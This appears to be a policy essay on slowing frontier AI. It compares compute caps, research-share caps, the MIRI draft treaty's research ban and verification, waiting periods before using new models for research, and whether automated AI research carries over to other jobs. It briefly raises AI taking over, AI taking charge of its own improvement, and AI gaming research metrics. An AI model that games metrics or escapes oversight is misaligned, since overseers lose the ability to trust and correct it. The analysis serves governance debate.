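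Barnett's estimates cover only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and early exploration. They also exclude the earlier research behind each innovation and many of the later tests that showed it still worked in large models. Those tests matter because methods such as mixture of experts help mainly at large scale. Barnett had no data on the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he did not study post-training. He also weighted every innovation equally. If the half that needed more compute brought most of the gains, the caps would have prevented much more than half of the progress.

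Among algorithmic innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, by 2028 the median innovation will need about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware requirement will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap on computing power that would have had little effect on research in 2017 could then block much of the research at the frontier.

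Even if a cut in compute did not slow algorithmic research at all (f = 1 in the formula for N), it would still delay more capable AI, because a company with less training compute needs more efficient software to reach each level of capability. With b at 1, a tenfold cut would make progress about 3.2 times slower. The total slowdown could therefore be large even if Barnett's conclusion about research is right.

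### Capping the share of compute used for research

A company barred from using its chips for research can still use them to serve customers. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, with the results published. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

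Larsen and Dean (2026) developed a similar idea in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in November. Companies would log what every chip is doing, classify the work and regularly publish the totals, which independent auditors would check. From January 2027, no company could use more than 15% of its compute for capabilities research, which includes training, experiments, data generation and the company's own use of AI for any of these, as well as safety research that also makes models more capable.

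In Larsen and Dean's example, a company now spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on customers. This split is plausible for at least one developer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use the year to prepare a more lasting policy. They also say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

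A year may seem short for a cut from 64% to 15%, which leaves a company with 4.3 times less research compute. The reason is that the cap limits a share of a growing total. The economist Li Gan calculates the effect in a formal model of the period between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the pace of research is

pace = research productivity of the current AI × (research share × total compute)^ε

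Gan sets ε to 0.5, so halving the research share reduces the pace by about 30%. Gan also assumes that total compute doubles every six months and that research productivity rises tenfold over the period, which lasts 18 months if nobody limits compute. Gan took the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project and describes the other settings as illustrative.

If total compute doubles every six months, it grows 4.3-fold in about 12.6 months. A company under the 15% cap therefore always has as much research compute as it would have had 12.6 months earlier without the cap. Even if it did no research for the first 12.6 months, it could then use its 15% to repeat the uncapped path at the same speed. So the cap can't delay any milestone by more than about 12.6 months, however strongly research depends on compute.

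The actual delay is shorter because the company does some research in the meantime. Under Gan's equations, a cut from 64% to 15% causes a delay of about nine months. If research depended on compute as strongly as in the tenfold-cut simulations, the delay would be about eleven months. Both results are close to Larsen and Dean's estimate.

The table compares this 7.7% cap, which is Gan's own example, with other limits. The results for those limits follow from the same equations and assumptions. Every limit begins when a company reaches the Automated Coder.

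| Limit on research compute | Months from Automated Coder to TED-AI | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | none |
| No research for 12 months, then the original share | 23 | 5 months |
| Share cut from 64% to 15% | 27 | 9 months |
| Share cut from 50% to 7.7% | 30 | 12 months |
| Amount frozen at its starting level | 32 | 14 months |
| Amount cut 4.3-fold, then frozen | 65 | 47 months |

The cut from 64% to 15% and the 4.3-fold cut in the last row leave the company with the same amount of research compute at first. But the cut in the last row causes about five times as much delay, because research compute is then frozen and the company gets no benefit from new chips. A regulator that capped the share of compute used for research would have to halve the cap every six months to keep research compute constant, from 15% to less than 4% after a year. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress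 if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total amount of research compute instead.

The AI Futures Project points out that a constant share adds most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. In Gan's example of a 7.7% cap, eleven of the twelve months of delay come in the first half of the capability scale, while the second half takes 3.8 months instead of 2.9. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is more valuable once AI is more capable, so it wants regulators to measure AI capabilities and adjust the required shares as those capabilities rise.

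Companies could also weaken a cap by buying more chips. Gan notes that a laboratory limited to a fixed share might invest more to regain its research speed, and serving more customers could help to pay for it. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue on the proposal's website that extra safeguards could limit the error in audits to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, one that reports using 15% for research might be using 21%. With ε at 0.5, its research would be about 18% faster than the cap is meant to allow.

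A cap on research that delays more capable AI could still speed up the replacement of human workers by existing AI. In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, the share of compute for customers rises from 19% to 51%, which would let companies run nearly three times as many copies of their current models. If a shortage of chips is keeping those models from taking over some kind of work, the cap could let them do so sooner.

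### Unused compute and other countries

A temporary limit also loses some of its effect after it ends, because companies keep adding chips while it is in force. In Gan's model, a year without capabilities research delays TED-AI by only about five months, because the company resumes it with four times as much compute.

The same problem affects international agreements. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes that the United States and China jointly pause frontier development while continuing to build up compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this compute could make AI safer but would greatly speed up an intelligence explosion if the agreement broke down. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how quickly the danger grows. In his example, a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up secretly if it began at the start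 of the agreement, but less than six months if it began after two years of growth in compute.

A limit in one country delays arrival only until developers elsewhere catch up. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If the exponent of 0.75 from the fivefold cut also applied to whole countries, Chinese developers working on their own would progress at about a fifth of the American rate. But they can also learn from American models and methods, which accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start in Gan's example. A slower American frontier would give them less to copy. Even so, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up within about a year if American companies stopped completely, and that American limits alone could therefore delay arrival by at most a year or so.

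## Restrictions on algorithmic research itself

Limits on computing power leave developers free to look for better algorithms, which let them do more with the chips they still have. Some proposals would therefore restrict research too. The strictest would ban work on more capable general-purpose AI, while milder ones would limit only how companies use AI to do that work.

### How a cap on training size wears out

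Suppose a regulator bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP because a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The margin is two orders of magnitude. If algorithms become a times more efficient every year, the number of years until a legal run can produce the dangerous model is

t = 2 / log10 a

That is about 4.2 years at threefold yearly progress, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.1 years at sixtyfold.

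The sixtyfold catch-up rate matters here because a cap fails once someone can cheaply reproduce what another company has already built. But part of that rate comes from one-time savings, so 1.1 years is the pessimistic end of the range.

A regulator could keep lowering the cap, but would soon have to monitor very small machines. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that as algorithms improve, inspectors must watch proportionally smaller chip clusters. They would start with clusters of more than 16 H100 chips. One H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal. If algorithms improved threefold a year, inspectors would have to watch individual home computers after about three and a half to four and a half years. At sixfold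 a year, it would take between two and three years.

Progress can also come in jumps, and a regulator would have little warning of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at a threefold improvement per year.

Developers can get around a training cap in other ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists letting a model compute for longer when it answers, distilling a stronger model, and fine-tuning an existing one, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

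### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose restricting research together with training and hardware. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers could build such AI safely, which might take decades.

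| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in a monitored facility |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those behind some well-known models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Anyone could still use existing models.

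The limits on training and on clusters support each other only if algorithms don't improve. An H100 can theoretically do about 10^15 operations a second. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years for 10^24. If algorithms became four times as efficient, the same cluster could match a 10^24 run in a year. A fourfold gain would take about 15 months if efficiency tripled every year, and about nine months if it grew sixfold every year.

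Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many sites outside monitored facilities, or to evade the training limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would classify this research as controlled or prohibited, and would monitor the controlled work. Member states would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting prohibited research. The wording is broad so that a company cannot escape the ban by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for particular tasks, would remain legal.

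The boundary would be hard to draw, because a method that makes a medical model train faster may work equally well for a general one. A ban that covered only algorithms might also miss much of the progress, since better data contributed more to efficiency than better training recipes did in Patel and Han's small models. The technical body could revise the categories and extend them to kinds of AI other than machine learning.

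Article IX covers enforcement. Each country would set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site.

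Parts of this have precedents. US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when a private citizen works it out. In the 1990s an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Neither measure shut down most of the work in a large commercial industry.

The agreement does not include a modelled estimate of the delay it would cause, but a rough calculation is possible. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) informally estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once the work became a crime. If the exponent λ in the growth law is 0.6, a tenfold fall in effort cuts the pace of algorithmic progress to a quarter. The training cap in the example would then last about 17 years instead of 4.2. With a hundredfold fall, it would last about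 66 years. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and one invention as important as the transformer would shorten either period. The calculation also assumes that people, rather than AI, do the research.

### Checking that nobody is doing the research

A country will not stop its own researchers for long if it suspects that a rival has carried on in secret. Scher lists 28 measures that could help. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that openly work close to the banned area, five check what monitored chips are doing, and three are meant to stop capable models and methods from spreading. A few, such as teaching researchers the rules, would encourage compliance without verifying it.

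Checks on chips work best if useful experiments need many chips. Inspectors could classify a data centre's workloads by their power draw and memory use, scan what AI systems are writing for signs of banned research, or allow chips to run only approved models. But researchers developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's study with fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A group that needed only small experiments could therefore run them on unmonitored chips.

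Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want to test its methods at scale. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of every sizeable training run for unfamiliar methods. A group that made a discovery unnoticed might then be caught when it tried to use it. Inspection fails if the group has its own large secret data centre, a case Scher considers the hardest problem.

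Other measures focus on people, so they work even when experiments are small. Scher ranks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the most effective ways to find secret projects. The US whistleblower programme for securities fraud, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, and automated tools could review the code at companies that used to develop frontier models. Investigators would probably have only tens of thousands of people to follow.

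That advantage disappears if AI can do the research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, as Barnett notes, but a handful can run it afterwards. A secret project would then need a copy of the model and some hidden hardware, but hardly any scientists who might reveal it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance research much on their own. METR's finding that AI has caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration now casts doubt on that view. An agreement that began today would probably have to monitor how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones.

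Barnett argues that governments should prepare early because some losses are permanent. If a chip-monitoring method fails, engineers can replace it, and inspectors might, with difficulty, recover chips that have spread to hidden sites. But he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method that thousands of people know. Deleting a dangerous model does not help much either, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and no one has found a way to prove that every copy is gone.

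He also doubts that governments will get a clear warning before it is too late. For now, he recommends modest steps: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing monitoring tools and requiring companies to report what their models can do. They would not slow research, but they would make it possible to enforce a limit later.

### Limits on using AI for AI research

A government could restrict the AI that helps with algorithmic research without restricting human researchers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that companies should wait at least some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Companies could still train newer models and sell them to customers. Auditors would examine what AI systems were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

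In November Anthropic's chief executive proposed a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for internal research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that includes this wait to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

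Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best model the company is already allowed to use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he had argued could greatly reduce the risk.

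The delays are longer than the waits because the loss builds up. At every level of capability, the company works at the pace that slightly weaker AI allows. For short waits, each 1% by which research would otherwise have sped up costs it about 1% of the waiting period. Adding up these losses gives

delay ≈ wait × ln(final pace / initial pace)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If research would have sped up tenfold, the delay is about 2.3 times the wait. In Gould and Bostock's results it is 2.6 times the wait for 14 days and 2.1 times for 60. The ratio falls for longer waits because progress is already slower under the rule, so the permitted model is not as far behind.

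As an invented example, suppose research would speed up tenfold over 18 months, with each step in capability raising the pace by the same percentage. A 60-day wait then causes a delay of about 110 days, and a nine-month wait causes one of about 13 months. If AI did not speed up research, neither wait would cause any delay. The AI Futures Project sees this as a political advantage, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to cause little delay.

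A stricter version would fix a capability level and never let companies use more capable AI for research. In the same example, research would stay at its initial pace, and the 18 months of progress would take 46 months. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares such freezes and waits with the caps on research compute proposed by Larsen and Dean. A compute cap slows a company immediately, whereas a wait or a freeze has most of its effect later, when AI does more of the research. elifland and romeo would combine the two approaches if politics allowed.

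The rules of a deployment delay affect what companies do during it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a delay that starts when a company files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. For 10 days, the company could use that version only for safety testing, but could keep training the model. The delay might later be extended to 90 days. She chose not to block training because better algorithms would accumulate during the pause, and the next training run could use them all at once.

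SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would cap compute and make companies wait before using new models for research, both from April 2027. Algorithmic progress can weaken the wait because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they improve almost fourfold in nine months. A new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could then match a nine-month-old model that took nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company could use it for research immediately. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they think the exemption for models under the limit could make the wait nearly useless against a fast takeoff, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption.

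The proposals differ greatly in how much anyone has calculated about their effect.

| Proposal | Restricts | Delay to the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| International agreement drafted at MIRI | Large training runs and capabilities research | No modelled figure; could last decades |
| Only models at least nine months old | AI used in research | About 13 months in the invented example |
| 60-day wait | Newest model in research | 126 days, modelled |
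| 14-day wait | Newest model in research | 37 days, modelled |
| 15% cap on research compute | Share of chips | About a year, roughly estimated |
| SB 27 | Share of chips and newest model in research | A year or so, "quite optimistically" |

The AI Futures Project also simulated its nine-month rule. The rule allowed faster progress at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high levels, than the project's proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and safety. The figure for SB 27 is a judgement, because the bill does not yet set the length of the wait or the level of the cap.

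### Whether progress would rebound

Chips accumulate during a temporary halt on large training runs, and critics argue that this "overhang" would let developers quickly make up the lost time. How much time they make up depends on whether algorithmic research stops too.

Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years, while the computing power available for such a run keeps growing fourfold a year. If algorithms also keep improving threefold a year, developers will have 144 times as much effective compute when the ban ends as when it began. That equals two years of normal progress, so they catch up after one round of training. If algorithmic research also stops during the ban, they will have only 16 times as much, which equals a little over one year of normal progress, so they are delayed by about 11 months. If the stock of chips also stops growing, the delay is the full two years.

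Restricting research does not remove the overhang entirely. When the restriction ended, researchers would have 16 times as many chips for experiments, and if labour and compute have equal weights, they would at first make progress about four times as fast as before. They would then make up some of the remaining delay, but probably not all of it, because new methods would still take time to find and to test in larger models.

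The example also assumes that companies keep buying chips at the old rate when they cannot train with them. Investors would have less reason to pay for these chips unless serving existing models brought in enough money. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition limit the yearly production of AI chips so that no country could stockpile them and then withdraw. A country would also have to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

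Waiting periods create a smaller overhang, because companies keep training and selling new models throughout. But companies also build up stronger models that they are not yet allowed to use for research, so if a government suddenly dropped the rule, research would speed up at once. With a nine-month wait, the speedup could be large.

### Other countries, safety research and postponed benefits

A research ban in one country is more exposed to foreign competition than a limit on data centres, because researchers can emigrate and take what they know with them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after a halt in the United States alone. The AI Futures Project puts the current US lead at four to eight months, but expects catching up to take about a year.

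Researchers who emigrate still need chips, which are easier to control than people. Parrack argues that the American advantage in computing power will matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers as well as more experiments. This makes a short slowdown less risky for the United States. The advantage would not protect a halt lasting decades, because other countries could build their own chip industries in that time. Scher and colleagues accept that even an agreement between the United States and China would last only a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

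The disagreement about foreign rivals is partly about how much time safety requires. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the competition permitted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

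A ban could also stop research that makes AI safer. Much safety work involves training models or studying the strongest ones, and the results often make models more capable too. The waiting rules mostly avoid this problem by letting companies test new models for safety straight away. To protect safety research more broadly, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

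Slower research also postpones the benefits of more capable AI. Amodei (2026) calls for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but also says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People would lose far more of these benefits from a halt of several decades than from a delay of 126 days. Scher and colleagues accept the losses from a long halt because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A reader who thinks the risk is much smaller has good reason to reject their agreement, but might still accept a 60-day wait.

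Even the strictest proposed agreement would let AI take over more human work. It would hold back the general-purpose AI needed for full automation, but firms could keep reorganising around existing models, and researchers could keep improving specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which the agreement explicitly allows. Many people could still lose their jobs to these systems.

Restrictions may also protect the companies that are already ahead. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a newcomer could not legally train a rival to the best existing models unless algorithms improved, and the research ban is meant to prevent such improvements. Today's leaders could keep selling their models for as long as the agreement lasted. Milder rules can exempt small developers. SB 27, for example, applies only to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year. But this exemption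 creates another loophole, because a start-up could use a large company's newest model for AI research without waiting. Lifland and colleagues worry that the start-up's discoveries would then reach the large company.

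## From automated AI research to replacing all other work

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would do one kind of office work at a handful of companies. For it to lead to AI that can do every job, advances in AI research have to make AI better at other work too, developers need data about that work, and somebody has to build machines to do the physical parts.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often accept together: that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up, that the faster research will quickly produce systems far more capable than people at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, should give all three together only about a 51% chance.

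### Whether research gains carry over to other work

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then make so much progress in one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company mostly wants to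 know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, which it can find out by trying the method. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism.

A system that excels at improving training methods might still be a narrow specialist. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. However, GPT-6 does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did, because learning methods are general. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding. Patel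 expects that if automated research fits the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, the resulting models will also be better at all kinds of tasks.

The history supports Patel on the direction of change, but the gains have been uneven. The same series of improvements made AI better at mathematics than most mathematicians, but AI still can't do all of a video editor's work. Another equally large improvement may or may not be enough for video editing, because nobody knows how far AI still is from doing the hardest jobs.

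The researcher Cindy Wu argues that somebody has to define a metric before AI can improve on it. She thinks that turning vague goals into measurable ones, without letting AI game the measure, is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that good general measures already exist. He suggests a model's loss on text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how fast a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

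Loss is the easiest of these tests to measure, but it would have reflected almost none of the progress from GPT-4o to o3. The other tests come closer to measuring how well a system learns, but none would show whether the system can run a hospital ward.

### Judgement that is hard to train

A model published in November 2026 gives some idea of how much Wu's objection could matter. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures Project's forecast with help from Claude Fable 5.2. In the new version, research produces value in three steps:

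1. Researchers run small experiments, and their judgement determines how good those experiments are.
2. They apply the best result at full scale. "Transfer" is the share of the gain that survives.
3. The improvement reaches real uses. "Validity" is how well the measured gain corresponds to real value, such as a more useful model.

As an invented example, suppose a method yields a 10% gain in small experiments, half of that survives at full scale, and half of what survives has real value. The company gains 2.5%. Perfect judgement about transfer would raise this to 5%, and any further increase would have to come from better validity or better experiments.

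Research taste includes judging transfer (whether a result will hold in a full-scale run) and validity (whether a better score on a metric reflects real value). Companies can train AI to judge transfer, because a full-scale run shows whether a prediction was right. They get much less feedback on validity, because real value is hard to measure, requires real-world tests to establish, and is easy to confuse with success at gaming the metric.

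In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace, roughly the difference between an average researcher and the best of 700. ronbodkin keeps this rate for judgement about transfer but lowers it to half a standard deviation for judgement about validity, which would take an average researcher past about seven in ten colleagues. With these rates and no deliberate slowdown in development, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate.

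AI learns to judge validity six times more slowly in this scenario, but the wait from November 2026 grows less than fourfold, from seven months to 27. This is because the rates are per year of progress at the 2025 pace, not per calendar year. Once automation makes overall progress six times as fast as in 2025, judgement about validity also improves by three standard deviations per calendar year.

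The half standard deviation is an assumption, but some evidence suggests that AI is better at the measurable kind of judgement. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. An attempt ended when the model had used 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours had passed. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each problem as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the baseline score with 2.3 times less experiment compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

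The trend in these results depends on the unit. The best models' advantage, measured by compute saved, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by final score, it has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both trends can hold if extra compute raises scores only slowly, because a slightly better score then corresponds to a large compute saving. Extrapolating the compute trend will give a much earlier date than extrapolating the score trend.

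AI does worse when there is no score to aim for. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's advantage over chance was a little over a third of the human one. The test used only 92 pairs, so the model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points. The test also couldn't show that a model's judgement was better than the researchers', because every disagreement with them counts as a mistake.

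Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. These results fit ronbodkin's distinction, but they don't show how quickly the weaker kind of judgement is improving, which the February 2029 date depends on.

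### Data about other jobs

Patel expects AI to produce most of the data it needs. He says the data improvements he and Han measured came mainly from better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. AI researchers can develop these methods without being experts in other fields, so an automated AI researcher could too.

However, filtering can only select from what people have written down, and much of what a salesperson or a site manager knows is unwritten. The writer Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin quotes, argues that the relevant data in most fields outside coding will become available only when companies use AI throughout the economy. If he is right, companies will have to use AI in a profession before it can do the work well, so the speed of adoption will limit how fast AI improves.

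Patel used to put more weight on this problem. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described an industry building practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He was puzzled that people who expected AGI soon were also enthusiastic about this training, which would be pointless if AI were about to learn the way people do.

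One answer is that automated research could enable AI to learn from less data. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected limitations such as AI's need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerates. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could master a job from as much experience as one trainee gets. Davidson and Houlden estimate that reaching this level would take two to six orders of magnitude of software improvement. If software improved sixfold each year, that would take about 2.6 to 7.7 years. If automated research made progress six times as fast, it would take 5 to 15 months.

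Copies could also share the work of learning. Seven hundred copies that each spent a day in a job would together gather about three years of experience. That helps with skills that give quick feedback, but much less with a job like lending. Nobody knows whether a lending decision was good until the borrower has repaid or defaulted, and better algorithms wouldn't make that happen sooner.

In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson says he thinks neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels only in the laboratory would stop a software intelligence explosion. This is more plausible for the explosion than for the later automation of other jobs. AI research generates its own data through experiments, so a laboratory could keep improving its models without learning much about how to manage a building site.

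### Physical work

Full economic automation also needs machines. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, expects full automation relatively late, but even he predicted in the debate that by 2027 AI would control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Cost is an obstacle as well as skill, because robots can still rarely do work as cheaply as people.

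AI could help make robots cheaper by doing the engineering. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a way to compare people's expectations. If, in 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress at the old human pace would these fields make in each calendar year? If robots need ten years of ordinary progress to become cheap enough, an answer of five means they get there in two years, and an answer of one means they still take ten.

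Factories then have to build the robots. If the world needed a thousand times as many robots as it has, for example, the stock would have to double ten times, which would take ten years if it doubled every year and five if it doubled every six months. Better algorithms can make existing robots more skilful overnight, and better designs may be quicker to build, but mines and factories are still needed to produce more robots. Faster algorithmic research therefore shortens the time to full economic automation by a smaller proportion than it shortens the time to TED-AI.

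Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about catastrophic risk from AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. They may agree with the AI Futures Project about the next two years of research and still expect most manual jobs to last for decades.

### Three forecasts and the reasons behind them

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
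|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR likely in 2027, with a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | AI is already speeding up research, and more automation will speed it up further |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 | AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI has mastered |
| Erdil | About a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation | Too little evidence that software alone can sustain an explosion |

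Earlier in 2026, Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he has since changed his mind. He still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. But he now thinks that AI can automate AI research without those abilities, and that this research can then give models the abilities they lack.

Besides mathematics and METR's findings, he cites internal figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to more than 26%. Over the summer, the top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 worth. The OpenAI figure measures AI use, which may grow much faster than the discoveries it leads to.

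Narayanan objects to a similar reading of Anthropic's figures. He argues that handing a task to AI is different from automating it, and that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process or making faster progress. The highest level on Anthropic's scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. He also points out that scientists have become individually more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and gets similar ideas.

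Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the software feedback loop. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI working with a fixed stock of chips will produce roughly ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, because he thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027 and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Davidson and Houlden's simulation also gave a low probability of very fast progress, with only about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in one year, even assuming AI research was already automated.

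The two agreed that their probabilities don't differ hugely, although their median dates do. Treating both milestones as one, a forecaster might give a 20% chance of arrival before 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040. Moving 30 percentage points from later years to the period before 2029 would bring the median forward by eleven years. A median is a poor summary when a forecaster thinks AI will come either very soon or much later.

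Erdil's forecast has also moved much earlier. In a previous interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu thought AGI was another three decades away and that even reasoning models lacked the intelligence of animals. His median is now 2040, 14 years away, for full automation, which is at least as demanding a target as AGI.

### How the question changes the answer

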